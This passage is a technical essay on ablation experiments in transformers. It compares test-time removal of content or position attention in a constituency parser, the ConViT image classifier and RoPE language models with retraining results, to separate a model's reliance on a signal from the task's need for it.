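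Every row of the ablation uses the same trained weights and the same sentences, so differences between training runs don't affect the drops measured in this parser. The drops could differ in another parser, because one trained from a different random start might divide the work between its layers differently, and testing a single model can't show by how much. It would be surprising if the gap of 1.05 between the halves were an accident of training, but the step of 0.08 for layers 3–4 could easily be one.

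The choice of sentences also has a small effect. Kitaev and Klein tuned the parser's settings on the development set, scored the parser on it four times per pass through the training data, and kept the version that did best. The intact parser's score of 93.15 is therefore slightly inflated, which makes every drop look a little larger than it would on new text. The effect is probably minor, since a later version with character-based word vectors scored 93.61 on the development set and 93.55 on the test set, but a difference of 0.06 still matters when compared with a drop of 0.25.

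### Later parsers kept the design, not the test

The factored encoder became a common starting point for other parsers. *Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar Parsing on Penn Treebank* (2019) uses it to predict phrases together with their main words, and *Concurrent Parsing of Constituency and Dependency* (2019) uses it to predict two kinds of grammatical structure at once. *Fast Rule-Based Decoding* (2022) still separates content from position in the same way.

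The follow-up papers that report ablations mostly tested their own additions. In *Rethinking Self-Attention*, Mrini, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2019) introduced a layer whose heads stand for grammatical labels. They tested its query vectors, the way it joins the heads' outputs, its feed-forward network and its dropout, which randomly blanks values during training. They cite the finding that separate content and position vectors improve accuracy, and build on it without switching either signal off. Yang and Deng's comparison of separate and mixed features is closer in subject, but they trained a new model for each version, so it measures how much the design helps, not how much a trained parser relies on either signal.

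Kitaev, Cao and Klein (2018), in *Multilingual Constituency Parsing with Self-Attention and Pre-Training*, placed two factored layers on top of BERT. They report no content or position ablation. The same test would mean something different there, because BERT's attention layers combine each word with its context before the parser receives it, so the "content" half would contain a good deal of information about word order.

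The ablation also covers only English, which relies on word order to show who did what to whom, although the original parser beat the best published results in eight of nine other languages. *A Morphology-Based Investigation of Positional Encodings* (2024) comes closest to extending the test to other languages. It measures how much worse models get, without positional encoding, at linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically, in languages that differ in how much grammar they express through word forms. But it removes position information from the whole model, whereas Kitaev and Klein's parser kept its position vectors and lost only the ability to direct attention with them.

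## What did it find in an image classifier?

In 2021, d'Ascoli and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ConViT, their image classifier. It got almost every image wrong with content attention off in all ten gated layers, but nearly half of them right with position attention off in those layers. The classifier therefore relied more on content attention, the opposite of the parser. The scores are also consistent with content mattering more in the later layers, but the design of the test makes that much harder to establish than the overall ranking.

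### The classifier and its score

ConViT sorts photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, into 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the model's first choice is correct, so random guessing would score 0.1%. The model divides each 224-by-224-pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 tokens. The ablation used the smallest version, ConViT-Ti, which has four heads per layer and a top-1 accuracy of 73.1% before anything is switched off.

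The model's code, in Hugging Face's *ConViT Model*, adds a class token only after the ten gated layers. This extra token doesn't represent any image patch, and the model predicts the category from its final vector. The ablation leaves the last two layers unchanged, so the class token can always collect information from patches based on their content.

At the start of training, when position gets 73% of the attention, each of the four heads centres its position attention on a different corner of the query patch. About three-quarters of that attention is split equally among the four patches that meet at the corner. The heads start out much like a small convolution, and training can then move the gates towards content.

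### The six scores

d'Ascoli and colleagues set the gates to 1 (content off) or 0 (position off) in 3, 5 or 10 layers:

| Gated layers altered | Accuracy, content off | Drop | Accuracy, position off | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | – | 73.1 | – |
| 3 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 35.0 | 38.1 | 53.1 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 71.8 | 46.8 | 26.3 |

The bottom row is the easiest to interpret because it covers every gated layer, so the order of removal doesn't matter. It shows that this model relies far more on content attention than on position attention. In the three-layer row, the two signals are nearly equal, differing by 1.2 points, or about 600 of the 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet validation set. That is too many to attribute to the choice of images, but a second training run could easily change the difference.

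d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that both signals are useful in the first gated layers and that content is more crucial in the last ones. That conclusion depends on which layers they altered, which they don't list. The code doesn't settle it either, since it has no switch for turning off a signal.

The rows almost certainly refer to layers 1–3, 1–5 and 1–10, counted from the bottom. The indirect evidence is that the learned gates in the trained tiny model suggest only the first four layers still use position. If the three altered layers had been the top three gated ones, 8 to 10, their gates would already have been close to 0. Setting them to 0 would have changed almost nothing, and the loss of 9.6 points would be very hard to explain.

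### Does content matter most in the last layers?

On that assumption, the differences between rows give the cost of each further group of layers:

| Layers added at this step | Extra drop, content off | Per layer | Extra drop, position off | Per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 4–5 | 27.3 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| 6–10 | 33.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 1.3 |

Measured in points per layer, switching off content attention reduces accuracy most in layers 4–5, in the middle of the network. But the model had only 35.0 points of accuracy left before the last step, and it lost nearly all of them. As a share of the remaining accuracy, the loss per layer is about 5% in layers 1–3, 25% in layers 4–5 and 48% in layers 6–10. The loss is therefore largest in layers 4–5 by the first measure and in layers 6–10 by the second, and the table gives no reason to prefer either measure.

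The comparison between the two signals is more reliable, and it shows a steady shift towards content. Removing content does 1.1 times as much damage as removing position in the first step, 2.6 times as much in the second and 5.3 times as much in the third.

Even this shift has another possible explanation, because each row alters more layers than the one before it. Depth and the number of altered layers increase together. Suppose all ten layers relied on content equally, and accuracy depended only on $n$, the number of layers without it:

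$$A(n) = \frac{73.1}{1 + e^{0.82(n-5)}}$$

This curve gives 71.9, 61.2, 36.6 and 1.2 for 0, 3, 5 and 10 layers, and the measured values are 73.1, 62.3, 35.0 and 1.3. A formula that doesn't include layer depth therefore comes within 2 points of every score in the content column, so we can't use that column to show that the layers differ. The close fit isn't evidence that they are alike either, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can easily fit four scores.

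The position column levels off. This could be because the upper layers don't need position, but it could also be because the model was approaching the accuracy it can reach with no position attention at all, whichever layers lost it last.

Altering the same number of layers at different depths would distinguish between the two explanations. Kitaev and Klein did this with their parser. In ConViT, it would mean switching off each signal in layers 1–3 and, separately, in layers 8–10, with everything else intact. This takes four runs, two of which are already in the table.

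### The gates and the ablation disagree about the upper layers

Removing position from layers 6–10 lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, or roughly 3,000 images. If the model used position only in its first four layers, accuracy should not have changed. The drop could have several explanations.

A gate value close to zero is still nonzero, and the average over heads can be close to zero even when one head still uses position. With four heads, one gate at 0.2 and three at 0 give an average of only 0.05.

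A small share can also have a large effect if it is concentrated on a few patches. For example, a head might spread its content attention evenly over all 196 patches and give position a share of 0.05. If its position attention still has its starting shape, four nearby patches each get a weight of about 0.014, three times as much as any other patch. Setting the gate to 0 removes the extra weight on these nearby patches.

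The third possibility is that the upper layers matter more once the lower ones are damaged. The model learned its gate values while its first four layers had position attention. In the ablation, those layers have already lost it, so the little that remains in the upper layers may be the model's only way of directing attention to a patch's neighbours.

Switching off position only in layers 6–10 would distinguish the last explanation from the other two. If accuracy stayed at about 73, the gates would be accurate for the intact model, and the 6.3 points would come from the damage to the lower layers. If accuracy fell by about 6 points, the gates would understate how much the upper layers use position.

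The gates also affect how to read the content column. Where a gate is near 0, switching content off replaces almost all of the head's attention, while switching position off replaces almost none. The large gap between the signals in the upper layers is therefore partly due to the gate values, so the ablation isn't a fully independent check on them. The position attention that takes over in those layers has also had little training since its gate fell, because the gate scales down its learning signal too.

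### Position vectors at the input stayed on

The main test kept the position vectors added at the input, so ConViT's content scores could still be higher for, say, patches near the top of the image.

In a separate test, d'Ascoli and colleagues removed the input vectors at test time. They compared ConViT-Ti with DeiT-Ti, an ordinary image transformer of similar size that has no other source of position. DeiT-Ti fell from 72.2 to 38.3, a loss of 33.9 points. ConViT-Ti lost only 6.0, since its gated layers still had position attention. The two tests on ConViT-Ti leave one combination out:

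| Position vectors at the input | Position attention in the ten gated layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 73.1 |
| Off | On | 67.1 |
| On | Off | 46.8 |
| Off | Off | Not tested |

The separate losses add up to 32.3 points. If each source can partly make up for the loss of the other, removing both would lower accuracy by more than that, to below 40.8. The 46.8 in the main test is therefore best read as accuracy without position attention, and accuracy without any position information could well be lower.

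With no position information, DeiT still picks the right one of 1,000 categories 38% of the time, even though rearranging the patches wouldn't change its answer. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels can show fur, feathers or part of a wheel, which is often enough to identify the category. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work with similar results and suggests that the patches' content also carries some information about the layout of the image.

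How much position helps also depends on the photographs. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) finds that on datasets where location in the image barely helps predict the category, models do better when trained without position vectors. ConViT's ablation used only ImageNet. Position might matter more in a collection where the sky is always at the top.

### Why adding the scores made the model ignore content

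The gate affected the outcome, since the version of ConViT with summed scores kept attending by position. *Transformed CNNs* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a head in such a model settles on whichever kind of attention is easier to use early in training and then stays with it.

The starting values make position the easier one. A head's position score falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so a patch five steps away starts with a score 25 lower than one at the centre, and its attention weight is below one in ten billion. The weight $A$ then hardly responds to changes in the score $s$, because the slope of the softmax is

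$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial s} = A(1 - A)$$

which is practically zero when $A$ is. Training adjusts the content weights by following such slopes. A distant patch could be an excellent match in content, and the head would get almost no signal to attend to it.

With the gate, content has its own softmax. Its weights start out nearly equal, at about 0.005 per patch, and it controls 27% of the attention from the first step. Distant patches can therefore influence training immediately.

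Ablating the version with added scores would presumably have shown that it relied almost entirely on position rather than content, on the same task and photographs. The parser also added its scores and still learned to use content, but its position attention didn't start from such a narrow pattern.

### The parser and the classifier compared

The image classifier relied more on content than on position, the reverse of the parser, which lost 20.70 F1 points without position attention and only 2.31 without content attention. The sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable between the two models because the classifier was scored on accuracy.

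The difference between the tasks is an obvious explanation. Parsing depends on which words are next to each other, whereas a photograph of a dog has the same label wherever the dog is. An attention head that matches patches by content can combine information from the patches that show the dog, even if they are far apart in the image.

However, the two models also differ in ways that have nothing to do with language or images:

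- The parser keeps word and position apart, so its content scores can't draw on position directly. ConViT's can, through the vectors added at the input, which softens the loss of position attention.
- The parser scores phrases from individual word vectors, which still identify the words. ConViT has to collect everything into a single class token, after ten layers of altered attention have mixed the patches.
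- ConViT's gates had turned most of its layers over to content before the test began, so removing content disturbed them far more than removing position did.

Each of these differences favours the result that was found, and two models aren't enough to tell how much of the reversal the differences explain. A parser with ConViT's gates, or an image classifier with factored attention, would be a fairer comparison.

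Both experiments suggest that content matters more in later layers, but the parser experiment gives stronger evidence because it compares equal numbers of layers at the top and bottom. The parser's change also looked much sharper when sweeping from the bottom up than from the top down, and the ConViT experiment swept only from the bottom up.

### Later vision models

No later study seems to have switched off both signals, layer by layer, in a newer vision model, but two have run tests similar to parts of this one.

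In *Transformed CNNs*, d'Ascoli and colleagues used the same gates in trained convolutional networks. They converted the last stage of each network into gated attention layers that initially imitated the convolutions they replaced, then trained the result for another 50 epochs. In the largest network whose gates they examined, the first of the four gated layers moved almost entirely to position, while most heads in the other three moved to content. This matches the order in ConViT, but all four layers are at the end of a very deep network, so even the first comes late in the model. They report only gate values, and they set a high learning rate for the gates to encourage the move to content.

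Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the position half of the test in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. They altered position information in trained image transformers without retraining them. In four models with position vectors added at the input, they identified about 20 internal features per model that encode a patch's row or column, and shuffled these features among the patches. ImageNet accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points. This is close to the 33.9 points DeiT-Ti lost when d'Ascoli and colleagues removed position information, although shuffling gives the model false positions instead of removing them.

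Four other models used only RoPE, so Mannes and colleagues could switch position off in any layer by leaving the queries and keys unrotated, and they did so from both ends of the network. For most of these tests they measured how well the similarity between patch vectors reflects the patches' distance in the image, on a scale from 0 (all rotations off) to 1 (intact model):

| Layers that keep their rotations | ViT-B trained by Naver | DINOv3 |
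|---|---|---|
| First six only | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Last six only | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Both models are 12-layer image transformers with the same kind of position encoding, but the later layers contribute more to this spatial structure in one and the earlier layers contribute more in the other. The measure describes the vectors inside the model, so a layer that builds spatial structure doesn't necessarily improve the classification. ConViT's six scores come from a single trained model, so the ranking of its layers may not carry over to other image classifiers.

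## Does a drop in accuracy show that the task needs the signal?

A large drop in accuracy shows that the trained model uses the signal, but not that the task needs it, because a model trained without the signal might have learned another way to do the task. A small drop is more informative about the task, because the altered model still does the task without the signal.

To compare reliance with necessity, write $A_{\text{on,off}}$ for the accuracy of a model that had the signal during training but not during testing, and label the other combinations in the same way:

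$$\text{reliance} = A_{\text{on,on}} - A_{\text{on,off}} \qquad\quad \text{necessity} = A_{\text{on,on}} - A_{\text{off,off}}$$

$$\text{reliance} - \text{necessity} = A_{\text{off,off}} - A_{\text{on,off}}$$

The last difference is the accuracy that retraining recovers. It is normally positive, because retraining could arrive at the ablated model's weights and should find something at least as good, although training can get stuck. When it is positive, reliance is an upper limit on necessity. Removing content attention from the trained parser lowered F1 by 2.31 points, so parsing probably needs content attention for about 2 points at most. Removing position attention lowered F1 by 20.70 points, which is too high a limit to be of much use.

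### A parser that never had content attention

Kitaev and Klein trained a parser that uses only position attention. It gives any two sentences of equal length the same attention weights, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "a man wrote the book". With eight heads, each layer can act like a convolution that covers eight neighbouring words.

The parser without content attention scores about 92.40 F1, which is 0.27 below the ordinary parser and slightly above the LSTM parser's 92.24. So a parser can do well without ever comparing words by content.

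The comparison with the 2.31 points lost at test time is indirect, because the 0.27 comes from the original, unfactored design and the 2.31 from the factored one. The original may have made poor use of content attention, in which case training without it would lower accuracy only slightly. A stricter comparison is between the position-only parser and the intact factored parser, which scores 93.15. That gap is 0.75, still only about a third of the loss at test time. Kitaev and Klein didn't train a factored parser with only position attention, which would have allowed a direct comparison. They also didn't train one with only content attention, so there is no retrained result to compare with the 20.70.

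### Limiting how far attention can reach

In their second pair of experiments, both on the factored parser, Kitaev and Klein limited how far away words could attend, rather than removing content or position attention. They first applied the limit to the trained parser, then trained new parsers under the same limit. Without a limit, the score is 93.15.

| Maximum distance | F1, limit at test time only | Drop | F1, limit in training too | Drop |
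|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.65 | 11.50 | 92.74 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 89.83 | 3.32 | 92.92 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 92.48 | 0.67 | 93.06 | 0.09 |

With attention limited to a distance of 5, retraining recovers 96% of the loss, partly because information can travel in stages. With a limit of 10, for example, word 31 can't attend to word 1, but it can attend to word 21, which has attended to word 11, which has attended to word 1. Over eight layers, information can cross about 80 words this way. A parser trained under the limit can learn to pass information in stages, which the original parser didn't have to do because word 31 could attend to word 1 directly.

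Retraining also changes what a head does when its usual target is out of reach. Kitaev and Klein suggest that the heads that nearly always attend to the start token use it to pool information about the whole sentence, or as a dummy target when they find no match elsewhere. Suppose such a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the start token and 0.1 to nearby words. If the start token is too far away, the softmax scales the 0.1 up to 1, and the nearby words enter the head's output at ten times their usual weight. The layers above were not trained on such outputs, but during retraining they can adjust to them, and the head can learn a different target.

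In a variant of the test, Kitaev and Klein exempted the first two and last two tokens of each sentence, including the start token, from the distance limit. At a distance of 5, the trained parser then scored 89.82 instead of 81.65, so losing access to those four tokens accounts for 8.17 of the 11.50 lost points. The same exemption raised the score of the retrained parsers by only 0.20, which shows that parsing hardly requires access to those tokens, even though the trained parser relied heavily on it.

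Kitaev and Klein conclude from the retrained parsers that long-distance attention is still essential for the best accuracy. "Essential" is a strong word for these differences. Each retrained score comes from a new parser, so chance variation in training affects the comparison. Judging by how much later parsers varied between training runs, the difference of 0.09 could easily be chance, and the difference of 0.23 is doubtful evidence. The loss of 0.41 is more convincing, and so is the rise in scores with distance in both versions of the experiment.

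### Language models that drop their position encoding

The parsers were retrained from scratch. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) instead started with language models already trained with RoPE, removed the rotations from every layer, and continued training for a short time. The paper calls this method DroPE and the extra training recalibration. The method was designed to make models work on longer texts than they had trained on, but the experiment also tests whether a trained model can learn to work without a signal it was originally trained with.

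The smallest of their existing models, SmolLM-360M, had trained on 600 billion tokens. After fewer than 5 billion tokens of recalibration, it was back to over 95% of its original performance. The table gives averages over six tests of reasoning and general knowledge:

| Model | Original | After removal and recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 60.25 | 60.62 |

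Recalibration is also extra training, so the small gains don't show that the models are better off without RoPE on ordinary texts. The larger model trained on 20 billion more tokens, 2% of its original training, and the smaller one on up to 120 billion more. The scores also don't measure how much the models originally relied on RoPE, because they had already adapted to its removal.

Another experiment keeps the amount of training equal. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model of about 500 million parameters for 16,000 steps and varied the step at which they removed RoPE. Lower perplexity is better:

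| RoPE removed | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| After 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

All four models were trained for the same number of steps, and the first three ended up without RoPE. The third predicts text as well as the fourth, which kept RoPE, but the first is clearly worse. A model of this design can therefore predict text just as well without RoPE, but it has trouble learning to do so from scratch.

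### Why it is harder to learn without position encoding

Gelberg and colleagues trace the difficulty to the start of training. Take the input "the the the the" in a decoder without position encoding. All the keys are identical, so the last token gives each of the four a weight of 0.25. Changing the query and key matrices doesn't change these weights, so this input provides no gradient for improving the matrices. With RoPE, the scores differ even between identical tokens. Suppose RoPE rotates a single pair of numbers by one radian per position, and the query and key have length 1 and point the same way before rotation. The scores at distances 0 to 3 are then 1, 0.54, −0.42 and −0.99, which give weights of about 0.50, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.07. Adjusting the matrices changes these weights.

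Real text isn't so repetitive, but a new model's token vectors are small random numbers, so they are all nearly alike. To show what follows, Gelberg and colleagues measure how far a head leans towards a chosen positional pattern, such as attending to the previous token:

$$A^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i} c_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j\le i} c_{ij} = 0$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $T$ the number of tokens. The numbers $c_{ij}$ describe the pattern, with positive values where it calls for attention and negative values elsewhere. If a head spreads its attention evenly, $A^c$ is zero. They prove that if the token vectors differ from their running average by at most a small $\varepsilon$, then in a model without position encoding

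$$|A^c| \le C_2\,\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left\lVert \frac{\partial A^c}{\partial W_Q} \right\rVert \le C_3\,\varepsilon$$

in every layer, with high probability, for constants that don't depend on the length of the text. The second inequality limits how fast training can change the query matrix towards the pattern, and the same limit holds for the key matrix. Attention that averages nearly equal vectors produces more nearly equal vectors, so the problem carries through to the upper layers. When they measured the slopes in new models, these were much smaller without RoPE than with it, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

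The proof covers only the first moments of training, but together with the perplexities it gives good reason not to conclude from a poor result after retraining that the task needs the signal. The 2.05-point perplexity gap between the first and last rows measures how much RoPE helps the model learn within 16,000 steps. Successful training without a signal can show that the task doesn't need it, but if training fails, the model may have needed the signal only to help it learn.

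All of these models are decoders, so the causal mask still gives them some information about order. Gelberg and colleagues removed only the explicit position encoding, so their results don't show that a language model could work without any position information.

### A signal that one model relies on and another does better without

In *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Shi, Yin and Li (2026) give two examples in which a model's reliance on a signal is the opposite of the task's need for it. They trained language models with 380 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. Each query and key in these models has 32 RoPE pairs, numbered from 0 (fastest) to 31 (slowest). Pairs 21 and 22 take 2,650 and 3,533 tokens to make a full turn, both longer than the training texts.

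At test time, Shi and colleagues stopped those two pairs from rotating but left the numbers in place, so the pairs could still compare content. They also trained new models in which only some of the pairs rotated. The retrieval score is an average over tasks that require finding a fact in a given text. The last column covers a harder task, finding a sentence hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens, twice the training length.

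| Pairs that rotate in training | Pairs stopped at test time | Retrieval (%) | Hidden sentence, 4K tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | None | 27.72 | 11.0 |
| 0–31 | 21–22 | 21.57 | – |
| 0–22 | None | 30.78 | 11.8 |
| 0–20 | None | 30.24 | 83.2 |

Stopping the two pairs in the trained model lowers the retrieval score by 6.15 points. The largest drop is on a task that involves extracting facts from long documents, where the score falls from 17.60 to 2.18. When Shi and colleagues stopped other neighbouring pairs, they saw no comparable drop on the tasks with the longest texts, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have this effect.

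The models in the last two rows differ only in whether pairs 21 and 22 rotated during training. Without that rotation, retrieval is 0.54 lower, but the search in long texts improves from 11.8% to 83.2%. The full model had learned to use a signal that helps on texts of the training length but hurts on longer ones. Shi and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but note that the model without these pairs still fails at some lengths, such as 3,000 tokens. Both models without the slowest pairs also retrieve better than the full one, although each score comes from a single model.

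How much the model relies on a signal also depends on the test. On commonsense questions, which are short, stopping the two pairs lowered the trained model's accuracy from 42.66% to 42.63%.

### Image classifiers trained without a signal

Image models repeat the pattern on a larger scale. The table sets the test-time losses of DeiT-Ti and ConViT-Ti beside the losses of models trained without the same kind of signal, all in points of ImageNet accuracy:

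| Signal | Loss when removed at test time | Loss when absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Position vectors at the input | 33.9 (DeiT-Ti) | 1.8 (DeiT-S) |
| Position attention | 26.3 (ConViT-Ti) | About 0.9 (DeiT-Ti compared with ConViT-Ti) |
| Content attention | 71.8 (ConViT-Ti) | About 7 (a model the size of ViT-Base) |

The 1.8-point drop comes from *CvT* (2021), whose own model combines attention with convolutions and needs no position vectors. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) found nearly the same drop, from 76.5% to 74.9%, in a larger model that learned from unlabelled images.

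If ConViT's gates had stayed at 0 throughout training, it would have been close to an ordinary image transformer such as DeiT-Ti, which scores 72.2, compared with 73.1 for ConViT-Ti. The 0.9-point difference is a rough estimate because the two models also differ in other details, but those details are very unlikely to conceal a loss of 26 points.

*Do You Even Need Attention?* (2021) removed content attention by replacing every attention layer with a feed-forward layer that mixes the patches. How much one patch contributes to another then depends only on their positions. A model of this kind the size of ViT-Base reached 74.9% accuracy without hyperparameter tuning. DeiT-B, a standard transformer of similar size, scores 81.8% according to *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026).

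No row compares two versions of exactly the same model, so the ratios between the columns mean little. But the differences are too large to come from model size alone.

How much accuracy a model loses when trained without position vectors also depends on what other spatial information it has. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* adds another source of spatial information to DeiT-B, and training this model without position vectors lowers its accuracy from 81.9% to 81.5%. In *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (2026), a model with a built-in preference for nearby patches and no position vectors did better than a plain transformer that had them. But *Depth-Wise Convolutions in Vision Transformers for Efficient Training on Small Datasets* (2024) reports that two small transformers became significantly worse without position vectors on datasets such as CIFAR-10. Those images are tiny,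 so a single patch may contain less information about the category.

### Removing terms of the score and retraining each time

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Spatial Attention Mechanisms in Deep Networks*, applied retraining to the parts of the attention score itself. They used a version of attention whose score is a sum of four terms:

$$s = \beta_1 E_1 + \beta_2 E_2 + \beta_3 E_3 + \beta_4 E_4, \qquad \beta_n \in \{0, 1\}$$

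$E_1$ compares the content of the query with that of the key. $E_2$ combines the query's content with the distance to the key, so that a certain word can look two places back. $E_3$ depends only on the key's content and can draw attention to a striking word from anywhere, and $E_4$ depends only on distance. Four switches give 16 combinations, and Zhu and colleagues trained a separate network for each. They did this for finding objects in photographs, for labelling every pixel of street scenes, and for translating English into German. Higher scores are better on all three tasks:

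| Terms kept in self-attention | Objects (mAP) | Street scenes (mIoU) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 38.8 | 76.7 | 27.7 |
| All except $E_1$ | 38.8 | 76.6 | 27.6 |
| All except $E_3$ | 38.8 | 76.7 | 27.7 |
| All except $E_4$ | 38.8 | 76.7 | 27.7 |
| Only $E_2$ | 38.6 | 76.3 | 27.4 |
| No self-attention | 36.4 | 71.9 | 20.9 |

Removing $E_1$, $E_3$ or $E_4$ lowers the score by at most 0.1 points after retraining, but removing self-attention altogether lowers the translation score by 6.8 points. The terms can evidently replace each other if the network learns to use the ones that remain. A signal with a necessity close to zero can therefore still carry useful information, because the remaining signals may be enough without it.

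The table covers self-attention, in which the words of one sentence attend to each other. A translation model also has attention from the words of the translation to those of the original sentence. Zhu and colleagues found that removing $E_1$ from this second kind of attention caused a noticeable drop in performance even after retraining, and that $E_1$ alone did almost as well as all four terms. This is the kind of evidence required to claim that a task needs a signal. To translate a word, the model has to find the matching word in the other sentence, and distance is a poor guide to where that word is.

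Zhu and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the common belief that attention works because it compares the content of queries and keys. For self-attention, the results show that a network can be nearly as good without this comparison, but not that ordinary trained transformers don't use it. The network with all four terms might depend heavily on $E_1$, and finding out would require a test-time ablation.

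The image results also have a narrower scope than the translation results. Zhu and colleagues added attention to the last two stages of a convolutional network. Convolutions already combine neighbouring parts of the image, so the network needed attention for less than a pure transformer would.

### When reliance is the right quantity

Someone who wants to explain a particular trained model can object that retraining doesn't address their question, because a retrained model has different weights and may work differently. A new parser scores 92.74 when each word can attend only to words within five places, but the old parser was still using words further away. The relevant score for predicting how the old parser will perform without those words is 81.65.

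This objection is correct, and it applies even if the two models score the same. The language model that dropped RoPE after 14,000 steps has almost the same perplexity as the one that kept it, but its heads must find the previous word by other means, so studying it would be a poor way to learn how the original model finds that word.

Which experiment to run therefore depends on what one wants to know:

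| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| How much does this trained model use the signal? | Remove it at test time, as in the parser and ConViT ablations |
| How well can a model do if it never has the signal? | Train without it, as with the position-only parser or the networks of Zhu and colleagues |
| Can a finished model learn to do without it? | Remove it and continue training, as in DroPE |

Kitaev and Klein treated the first two questions separately, and retrained the parser to test whether long-distance attention is essential to parsing. Their ablation supports their claim that position attention contributes most "to our model", but not the broader claim that parsing requires position attention more than content attention.

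## Can the replacement value, or compensation by other layers, distort the result?

Both can distort the result, usually in opposite directions. Removing a signal can put the model into a state that no real input produces, and the damage then exceeds what losing the signal alone would cause. Other layers can also compensate for the loss, so the damage understates the signal's role in the intact model. Neither the parser ablation nor the ConViT ablation includes a control for either error, but experiments on other models give a rough idea of how large these errors are.

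### How a zeroed score can produce unfamiliar attention

Setting the content scores to zero removes a factored head's preference based on content, but it may also give the head attention weights that it never produces otherwise. Suppose a query attends to three keys with position scores of 0, 0 and 3. The content scores are 4, 0 and 0 in half of the sentences and 0, 4 and 0 in the other half.

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
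|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, first half of the sentences | 0.721 | 0.013 | 0.265 |
| Intact, other half | 0.013 | 0.721 | 0.265 |
| Content scores set to zero | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.909 |
| Attention weights averaged over all sentences | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.265 |

The third key always has a weight of 0.265 in the intact head. Zeroing the content scores raises it to 0.909, so later layers receive more than three times the usual amount of its value vector. A drop in accuracy would then have two causes: the head's weights no longer depend on which key matches, and later layers receive an unfamiliar mixture of value vectors. Averaging the weights also removes the information about which key matches, but it keeps the third key's weight at 0.265.

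### Replacing attention with its average

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, applied this kind of averaging to trained text encoders. Their method, PAPA, runs a model on a collection of texts $D$ and averages each head's table of attention weights $A^h$:

$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i^h$$

The head then uses the same table $C^h$ for every text. It can still attend to the previous token if it usually does so, but it can't look for a particular word. In about 90% of the tables, tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% of the tables put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

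PAPA therefore comes close to switching off content attention in models that don't compute it separately. It isn't exactly equivalent, because Hassid and colleagues moved the end marker to a fixed position in every input. A head that attends to this marker based on content will still attend to it through the fixed table.

They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in a 12-layer base version and a 24-layer large version. They froze the models' weights and, for each task, trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal vectors. The six English tasks were recognising names of people and places (entities), tagging parts of speech, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), classifying sentiment (SST-2), spotting paraphrases (MRPC) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

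Replacing every attention table lowered scores by 8% on average relative to the original models. Replacing only the half of the heads that depended least on the input had little effect, and the models with the best original scores lost the most. Hassid and colleagues report that no drop was greater than 20%, presumably meaning 20 points, because RoBERTa-base lost a third of its CoLA score.

They also compared several replacements in RoBERTa-base:

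| Attention weights | Entities | Parts of speech | CoLA | SST-2 | MRPC | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Average, then adjusted by training | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Fixed pattern that fades with distance | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
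| Zeros | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The zeros here replace the attention weights rather than the scores, so the heads output nothing. Entity recognition loses 0.35 with zeros but only 0.03 with averages, so it looks heavily dependent on attention only in the first case. Averages remove the head's response to the current words, while zeros also remove its fixed pattern. The extra 0.32 is therefore partly a real loss of information about neighbouring words and perhaps partly damage from an unfamiliar state, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

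Like the averages, the fixed distance pattern doesn't depend on the words, but it scores 0.12 lower on entities and 0.23 lower on CoLA. So it matters whether a replacement resembles what the head normally does.

### What the 8% and the probe can hide

The 8% compares the altered models with a score of zero, but a model without any attention scores far above zero on most of these tasks. The zeros row is a more useful baseline. For entities, attention adds 0.35 to that baseline and the averages preserve 0.32 of it, or 91%. The same calculation for all six tasks gives:

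| Task | Share of attention's contribution that the averages preserve |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% |
| Entities | 91% |
| SST-2 | 64% |
| CoLA | 58% |
| MRPC | 40% |
| MNLI | 25% |

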